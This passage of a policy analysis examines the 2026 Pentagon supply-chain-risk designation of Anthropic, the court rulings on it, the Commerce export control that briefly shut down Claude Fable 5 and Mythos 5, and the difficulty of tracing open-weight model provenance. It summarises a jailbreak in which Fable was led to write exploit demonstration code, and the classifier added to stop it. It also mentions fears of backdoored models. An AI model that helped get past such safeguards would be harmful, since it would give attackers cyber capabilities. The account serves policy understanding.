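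On February 24, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### The designation and the lawsuits

President Trump responded on February 27 by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

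The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, completed a four-page memo on March 2, the next business day. Hegseth signed the determinations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and said they were "very close".

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company can challenge a section 4713 exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and must do so within 60 days. Anthropic therefore needed a second case, in a federal district court in San Francisco, to challenge the other measures. Anthropic says it did not receive the full written determination under section 4713 until March 19 (Anthropic, 2026).

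By then the Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies had also begun cutting off Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

### The California rulings

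On March 26, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. She rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the law let the government treat an American company as a potential adversary in this way, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

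Before the judge ruled, the government had already retreated far from Hegseth's post. Its lawyers said that the section 3252 designation did not stop defense contractors from using Claude in other work. Contractors could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

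In her final judgment on August 27, Lin found that section 3252 is about covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that asking difficult questions or refusing to sign a contract does not make a supplier an adversary.

The evidence also weakened the Pentagon's case. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that many IT suppliers could do the same.

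She also found serious procedural failures. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record showed no sign that anyone had considered one. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon had used Michael's instead.

Lin also held that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and by giving it no chance to respond first. Michael's own memo was damaging evidence of retaliation because it cited a reason that had little to do with whether Claude contains a backdoor. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

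### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case, though it agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained vital technology during an active conflict.

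In June, Anthropic received the Pentagon's decision on whether to reconsider the exclusion. A second petition followed, and the court combined it with the first, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court rejected both petitions by a 2–1 vote.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, sets out their reasoning. Anthropic argued that section 4713 is aimed at people who intend harm. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. On that reading, neither word requires a bad motive or secrecy, so the majority focused on what Anthropic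 might do, whatever its reasons.

On this reading, a company could create a supply-chain risk by designing its model to refuse a task that the Pentagon considers permitted. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic would do this, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority also said that judges owe the Pentagon more deference when a decision depends on assessing national security.

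Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert a system. She warned that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon found unreasonable would present "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. An honest disagreement over contract terms could then be enough to exclude a company.

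Her objection is hard to dismiss, because nearly every American frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. A Pentagon laboratory working on defences against chemical weapons, for example, might reasonably find a model too restrictive if it refused to help design one. Under the majority's reading, that refusal could count as the developer manipulating its product to deny a function. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding the developer was necessary and that no less intrusive measure would do. But these requirements may provide little protection if courts defer heavily to the Pentagon on those findings too.

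#### The two courts compared

| Question | Judge Lin, on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, on section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier have a foreign link? | No, but it must be an adversary | No |
| Is open insistence on contract limits a supply-chain risk? | No; the law is aimed at covert sabotage | It can be, if the company might build those limits into its product |
| How far should judges defer? | They should defer on national security, but the government needs a specific basis for suspecting sabotage | Further, because the decision involves a national security assessment |
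| Did the government violate the Constitution? | Yes, through retaliation and lack of notice | No |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" might "subvert" a system, while section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. A judge could therefore rule, without contradiction, that section 4713 applied to Anthropic and section 3252 did not.

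The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Both courts considered retaliation claims based on largely the same events, and the wording of a statute cannot excuse a First Amendment violation. But Lin was also ruling on Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which went much further than the exclusion before the D.C. Circuit.

### What is now in force

The section 4713 exclusion, in force since March, lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that use of Claude by either the department or its contractors was a risk.

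Lin's judgment covers the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Under it, civilian agencies can buy Claude, and contractors can use it in work unrelated to the Pentagon. An interagency review could eventually extend the section 4713 exclusion to civilian agencies, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

The two designations have caused some confusion. In early September, about a week after Anthropic won in California, Michael said the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He was right, because Lin's judgment did not affect the designation under section 4713.

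A company with an Army contract to write logistics software can be barred from using Claude on that contract, much as it is barred from using DeepSeek. But the fiscal 2026 defense act still lets it use Alibaba's Qwen.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two appeals courts disagree about the Constitution, the Supreme Court will have a good reason to take the case.

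### The Pentagon's side

The Pentagon had a legitimate worry, because a commander who relies on Claude needs to know that it will work, and it hardly matters whether a refusal comes from malice or principle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

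Some of Anthropic's behaviour added to the worry. According to Michael, its leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits, which would be a strange arrangement during a battle. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when speaking to another supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

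The Pentagon also had a point about testing, because the House chairmen's warning that tests can miss hidden behaviour in Chinese models applies to Claude for the same technical reasons. Lin answered that the warning applies equally to other American models. The Pentagon could reply that Anthropic had an unusual motive, because it cared enough about its two limits to risk losing the military as a customer. But a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to spend months stating its objections and offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, as Amodei did.

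Lin thought Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted his claim that Anthropic was a security risk. The criticism seems a little unfair, since the military could find Claude essential and still worry about depending on Anthropic.

Michael's email of March 4 is much harder to explain, because it indicates that he was close to signing a contract with Anthropic a day after the designation. The government told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. If Michael believed that, he had little reason to sign one. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, also reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. The evidence supports a decision to choose another supplier much better than a finding that Anthropic was a potential saboteur.

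The Pentagon could have done some of this with ordinary powers. It could have stopped buying Claude and tried to debar Anthropic. Debarment would also have restricted many subcontracts, but it usually requires notice and evidence of a recognised cause, such as fraud or serious failure to perform. The supply-chain laws offered a faster way to exclude the company from the Pentagon's entire supply chain.

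### How far this counts as spillover

This is a real case of spillover because the government used a power designed mainly for foreign threats against an American frontier developer, and an appeals court upheld part of that action. Lin's judgment limits the damage but leaves the section 4713 exclusion in place.

The designation is poor evidence, however, that restrictions on Chinese AI caused Anthropic's trouble. Both laws predate the DeepSeek bans, and the dispute was about Anthropic's contract. Even the D.C. Circuit's April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. The same dispute could easily have happened without any state or agency ban on Chinese models.

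The Pentagon excluded Claude because it objected to limits that Anthropic defended partly on safety grounds, not because the model was too capable or too easy to misuse. The designation was therefore not a safety rule. Other developers may conclude that they should place fewer restrictions on military use, which is the opposite of what most advocates of AI regulation want. The June export control on two Anthropic models was a separate action under a different law.

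Officials could reuse the two laws this way because Congress, though thinking mostly of foreign suppliers, did not limit either law to them. Even Lin and Henderson would presumably let the government exclude an American company that secretly sabotaged its product. By contrast, an official would have great difficulty applying the fiscal 2026 defense act's DeepSeek ban, or its tests for other developers, to Anthropic. A ban that openly singles out Chinese companies may therefore be safer for American developers than a general security power that Congress expects officials to use mostly on foreigners.

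Court rulings that protect Chinese companies can also help American ones. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company. Nine days later, Judge Lin relied heavily on that decision when she held that Anthropic should also have received notice and a chance to respond.

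The September ruling could make it easier to exclude Chinese models. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, an agency does not have to show that Alibaba means harm. It could argue that by training Qwen to avoid certain political subjects, Alibaba manipulated the model to deny users a function. The agency would still have to explain why a less intrusive measure, such as retraining the model, would not be enough.

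## How export controls aimed at rivals were applied to an American model

On June 12, 2026, three months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night. Commerce acted under export-control law. In AI, it had previously used that law almost entirely to keep American chips away from China and other rivals.

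### From chips to model weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which civilian products with possible military uses need an export licence. Its rules cover goods, software and technical information, and they can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If a chip designer in Texas shows controlled blueprints to a Chinese colleague in the same office, that counts as exporting them to China. US permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

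BIS usually creates new controls by publishing a regulation. It can act faster by privately sending one company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before announcing a broader rule. In August 2022, for example, a letter required Nvidia to get a licence before selling its best AI chips to China, and a public rule followed in October.

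The Biden administration extended export controls to models in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was mainly a worldwide licensing system for chips, but it also created the first export classification for model weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models of any size. A developer would have needed a licence to copy a closed model's weights to a server in many foreign countries, while a competitor could have published the weights of an equally capable model without one. The rule did not stop people abroad from using a closed model over the internet, because that would not move the weights.

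The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but did not formally remove it until November 19, 2026. The classification for model weights was therefore still in the rulebook when Commerce wrote to Anthropic, although Commerce had said it would not use it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), the regulation that removed the rule, confirms that BIS never enforced it. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, but the announcement came nearly four months later.

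Congress was meanwhile considering a different gap in export controls, which may let a Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced American chip rent time on one in another country. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law generally doesn't cover remote use. The bill was not yet law in June.

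### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

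Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

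Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two legal authorities Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on exports that could help military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users might obtain the models, but he gave no evidence and did not explain what those users could do with them.

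The letter did not prohibit Americans from using Fable, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposed the order, points out that people sign up with an email address and can easily disguise their location. Blocking every foreign connection would not have been enough, because a French engineer working in San Francisco also counted as a foreign person. So did many of Anthropic's employees, possibly including researchers it needed to fix the problem.

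Anthropic might have been able to keep a few American customers connected, such as defense contractors that already check their employees' citizenship. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. But a mistake could have led to criminal charges, and citizenship checks would have taken time to set up, so switching off both models was a reasonable way to comply on a Friday night.

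#### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government considered the jailbreak serious. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated it, and that it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. The official who spoke to Axios said the models needed to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

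Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk of the model spreading (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, said the company had received only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood the technique, someone had asked Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. The flaws Fable found were simple and already known, and other public models could find them too.

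After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic added that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

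Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most specific evidence either side has offered. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, but if the comparison is right, Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing new. The government still had some reason to worry, because Fable is the same model as Mythos, which Anthropic says can find and exploit flaws better than any other model. Someone who got past the safeguards on an easy task might have tried the same technique on a hard one. Anthropic replied that the technique only gave access to routine defensive work, which Fable blocked as a precaution. The public evidence favours Anthropic on what Amazon found, but it cannot show how far beyond those examples the technique would have worked.

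The two sides may also have been applying different standards. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between restricting a model because it adds to what attackers can already do and restricting it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's defence depends on the first standard. The second has some merit, since a government that waits for proof of a new danger may act too late. But it would cover nearly every frontier model, and Commerce did not publicly explain why it picked these two. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

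### How the models came back

Commerce faced criticism almost at once. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked it to lift the restrictions, partly because defenders were using the models. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a list of 12 questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked, among other things, whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether other developers had received similar letters.

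On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

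Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable remained off. This order makes some sense if the main concern was who would use the models, because Commerce could approve Mythos's users by name but could not do the same for hundreds of millions of people.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos remained limited to American organisations that the government had approved, according to the Associated Press report *Trump Administration Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Models* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Although the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic said it was still working with the government to add other partners, including foreign ones.

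To get Fable back, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic made four commitments as well:

- Government testers will get early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
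- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share its fixes for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic had already been doing some of this work with the government. The company has not said what would happen if it broke a commitment, but Lutnick had shown that he could restrict its models within hours.

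### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law mostly governs moving things from one place or person to another. When someone in Canada uses a hosted model, the weights never leave the provider's servers. Commerce could argue that one of three things had been exported.

| What is exported | Whom Commerce could restrict | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreigners who can copy or inspect them, such as some Anthropic staff | Ordinary users never receive them |
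| Certain outputs, such as attack code | Foreigners who receive those outputs | Lutnick's letter named two models and no particular outputs |
| Access to the model | All foreign users | BIS has generally treated remote use of software as a service, which needs no export licence |

As Rozenshtein says, the model's weights are the easiest to defend as controlled technology, but controlling them alone would not have required Anthropic to cut off any ordinary customers.

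To restrict users inside the United States, Commerce would have to show that letting them use Fable "releases" its technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access counts as a release only if it actually reveals the technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce will probably respond by pointing to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If a Chinese laboratory can make a good copy of Fable this way, access might reveal enough of the technology to count as a release.

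The journal replies with an analogy to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can often work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The analogy is helpful, though distillation may be easier than reconstructing source code, since American security agencies allege that Chinese companies do it on an industrial scale. Even so, distillation takes a huge number of answers, so it is a good reason to block suspicious bulk use but not to stop a Canadian lawyer from asking one question.

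BIS took a more cautious approach to rented chips in November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows the centre will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China. Because the requirement applies to physical shipments of chips, BIS did not have to define renting them as an export. It was less cautious about existing data centres, which must get a licence to continue supplying such customers or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the bureau's assertions about past remote access contestable.

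#### Outputs as controlled technology

Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer from Fable might need a licence if it gave a foreign user working instructions for building a controlled cyberattack tool, much as an engineer's email with the same instructions would. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some cyberattack tools are controlled items.

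This is plausible for a small number of answers, but it does not explain why a foreigner should need a licence to have Fable summarise a contract. Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too unreliable to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which leads back to the dispute about the jailbreak. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not name any controlled item that Fable's answers could help someone build.

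#### The emerging-technology power

The 2018 act lets Commerce impose an interim control by informing a company that it needs a licence, so Commerce could use a letter. But the technology must first go through a process to identify it as emerging and essential to national security. The House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed the interagency review and public notice that they understood the law to require.

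Kessler said at the July hearing that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one. That may be true for letters issued under the military-intelligence regulation, but it does not explain how Fable became an identified emerging technology three days after its release. The act applies only to exports and transfers, but it does not settle whether using a hosted model counts as either.

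The military-intelligence regulation lets BIS send letters quickly, but it covers only particular countries, and Canada and Japan are not among them. Commerce could fairly reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account through Canada, but the same reasoning could require a worldwide licence for almost any internet service.

No court has settled these questions in a published ruling on the Anthropic letter. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with developers in Canada, sued on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports its argument that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, and TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports its argument that no export classification covers access to hosted models. Commerce lifted the control a week after the suit, which removed most of the practical reason for the case. Such suits are also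 difficult because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. A challenger generally has to show that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

### How strong the evidence of spillover is

The Fable case is good evidence that powers meant to keep technology from foreign rivals can bind an American frontier developer. Lutnick's stated concern was military intelligence in countries such as China, and Commerce had regularly used this kind of letter to stop chip sales to China. Anthropic lost its newest product for almost three weeks and had to change its safeguards to get it back. The order worked as an improvised safety rule because it pushed the company to limit its model further, whereas the Pentagon's designation punished Anthropic for limiting what Claude would do.

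The government also had no obvious domestic power to achieve the same result. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models and, as the R Street Institute notes, ruled out mandatory licensing. The institute accuses the administration of using the letter to impose the licensing system that the order had rejected. Just Security thought Commerce might have no alternative to private, one-off orders unless the government would consider broader safety rules.

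The case is much less informative about bans on Chinese models. Lutnick did not rely on any definition or power from the measures against DeepSeek. Export controls always apply first to the exporter, so it was not surprising that Anthropic needed the licence. Commerce's claim of authority over foreigners' use of a hosted service anywhere in the world was new, and in practice it took the product away from Americans too.

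Chinese developers were largely unaffected. Anthropic said Kimi K2.7 could reproduce everything in the Amazon report, but during those weeks an American company could use Kimi and not Fable. S&P Global reported in July that BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, and cited research that called this the longest gap since 2008. Export controls justified by the threat from China can therefore restrict an American model more than its Chinese competitors.

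### From one letter to a review of new models

Officials have since threatened export controls more openly than they have imposed them. No second letter of this kind to an AI developer has become public, but such letters are confidential, so one could exist.

OpenAI was the next developer to face restrictions. The government asked it to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, and a limited preview began on June 26, the day Mythos partly returned. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of June 27. The request to OpenAI weakens the suspicion that the administration only wanted to punish Anthropic, a suspicion Defense Secretary Hegseth had encouraged by celebrating the export control. The government did treat OpenAI more gently, since there is no sign that Commerce sent it a letter.

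By mid-July, the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, two people told CNBC for *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those decisions themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. But Lutnick had publicly said his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

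Kessler made the threat explicit at the July hearing, when Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer take part in a voluntary review. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in Trump's June order. That order lets a developer give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. A developer can legally refuse, but it would have to consider what happened to Fable.

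The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had received it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

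That description is mostly fair. A standing review of new American models now exists, and officials have threatened to use export law on developers who avoid it. But the review lacks a public standard that developers can try to meet and a formal decision that they can appeal, both of which a real licensing system would have. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for a clearer process, and Anthropic wants it written into law.

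BIS moved further from written standards in November, when it formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal removed the only export classification written for model weights, along with its computing threshold, but BIS kept its power to send letters.

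## Whether a limit on open weights can stop at Chinese models

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and the export control on Fable both concerned closed models. Restrictions on Chinese AI could affect American open-weight models too. Lawmakers who decided that Chinese weights were too dangerous to publish might decide the same about Amazon's. A ban meant only for Chinese models might also cover American ones, because people constantly copy, rename and modify published weights.

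In June 2026, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, as Lawfare noted. If a company in Ohio merged that model with an American one and published the result under a new name, officials would have to decide whether it was Chinese, Brazilian or American. Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, asked how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted on a European server.

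### How reliably can anyone identify a Chinese model?

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived from another if its makers started from the other's weights. The definition covers further training and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper machines.

An investigator who has both sets of weights can usually detect this kind of relationship. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a test that does not need the training data. It multiplies weight matrices from the same part of a network and checks the result for structure peculiar to one training run. In experiments, the test separated fine-tuned, trimmed and compressed descendants from models trained independently or by distillation.

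*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that many tests of whether two models are related rely on symmetrical evidence, such as how similar the weights are, which does not show which model came first. This could be a serious problem for American developers because DeepSeek has published models based on Meta's Llama. A Texas start-up's own Llama derivative might look like a relative of a DeepSeek model even though it has no Chinese ancestor. The paper proposes a test to infer which model is the parent, but it also requires the weights.

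Regulators and customers can often see only a model's answers. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test for this situation but assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model or its interface to evade detection. That assumption is reasonable when auditing an honest company, but a company hiding a banned model could filter the test questions or change the model's answers.

Another method relies on language models memorizing recent training examples better than earlier ones. According to *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), a model's behaviour therefore contains traces of the order of its training data, and a derivative inherits them. These traces could provide good statistical evidence, but the investigator needs to know the original order. Moonshot is unlikely to give American officials training records that would help them enforce a ban on its models.

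Even a fairly accurate test could produce many false accusations at scale. A test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unrelated models would falsely accuse 1,000 out of 100,000 models with no Chinese ancestry. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most existing methods use thresholds chosen by experiment or pick the most similar candidate. Picking the most similar candidate will name the wrong ancestor if the right one is not among the candidates. *Training Leaves Traces* recommends combining test scores with release records and human review, which is practical for one disputed product but slow for a whole repository.

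None of these methods settles disputes about distillation. Moonshot denies distilling Kimi K3 from other models, and Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security, thinks Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected K3. The timeline is useful evidence, but officials could not reliably ban distilled models if each case required an argument like this.

### Why American hosts would do most of the enforcing

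American officials have little power over Alibaba's engineers in Hangzhou, but they can give orders to Hugging Face and American cloud companies. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* explains that open weights divide control among several parties. The developer controls training and release, while a repository controls what it displays about a model's origin, which files it checks and who can download them. Stout likewise argues that companies that provide access to models are often in the best position to act.

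A repository that had to keep out Chinese models would need to question everyone who uploaded a model, including American students. It could ask for a record of which earlier models each upload was built from, and test the uploads that looked suspicious. Refusing any model with incomplete records might be cheaper. In that case, a rule that mentioned only China would make it harder for Americans, particularly hobbyists who keep poor records, to publish their own models.

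Export controls on open models could do more harm. Another Just Security article warns that such controls would require developers to verify their users' identities, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful.

Banning a short list of specific models would harm American developers less than a blanket ban. The White House preferred this approach, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions on Chinese open-weight models*. A repository could block exact copies of the listed models. Anyone could evade this check by changing the weights slightly, but it would rarely flag an original American model. If the government bans any weights at all, that trade-off is probably worth accepting.

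### What export law can still control

US export rules generally exclude software and technology already available to the public without restrictions. Once Amazon posts a model's weights for anyone to download, a person in China can usually obtain them without Amazon needing a licence. Even the AI Diffusion Rule exempted open weights, because Commerce judged that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*.

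A ban on Kimi would probably use Commerce's power over technology from foreign adversaries. Officials could not easily use that power against Amazon's Ergo, because Amazon is not under Chinese ownership, control or jurisdiction. They would need another authority, and the obvious one excludes published material.

This makes legal spillover less likely, but the exclusion is in a regulation that Commerce can change. In 2020, Commerce changed it so that computer files a machine can use directly to make a gun remain under the export rules even after someone posts them online. Commerce could write a similar exception for the weights of models that are good at cyberattacks.

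Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". The measures Washington has used or discussed suggest several possible chokepoints, which would affect American open models very differently.

| Stage | What officials could control | Effect on American open weights |
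|---|---|---|
| Before training | Advanced chips and the data centres that rent them out | Small, if the rule targets Chinese companies |
| During training | Foreign access to closed American models that could be used for distillation | Small, though closed developers could lose customers |
| After training, before publication | Transfers of the finished weights | Potentially large |
| After publication | Private technical help to listed companies | Small, because anyone could still download the weights |

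Restrictions on chips are the easiest to confine to China, because a chip has a buyer and a delivery address, while anyone can copy a model file, which makes it much harder to trace. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on data centres distinguishes between buyers and destinations. Besides the limits on supplying Chinese companies, it requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent if they report certain information. Chip controls can slow the development of future Kimi models, but they don't restrict the use of the current one.

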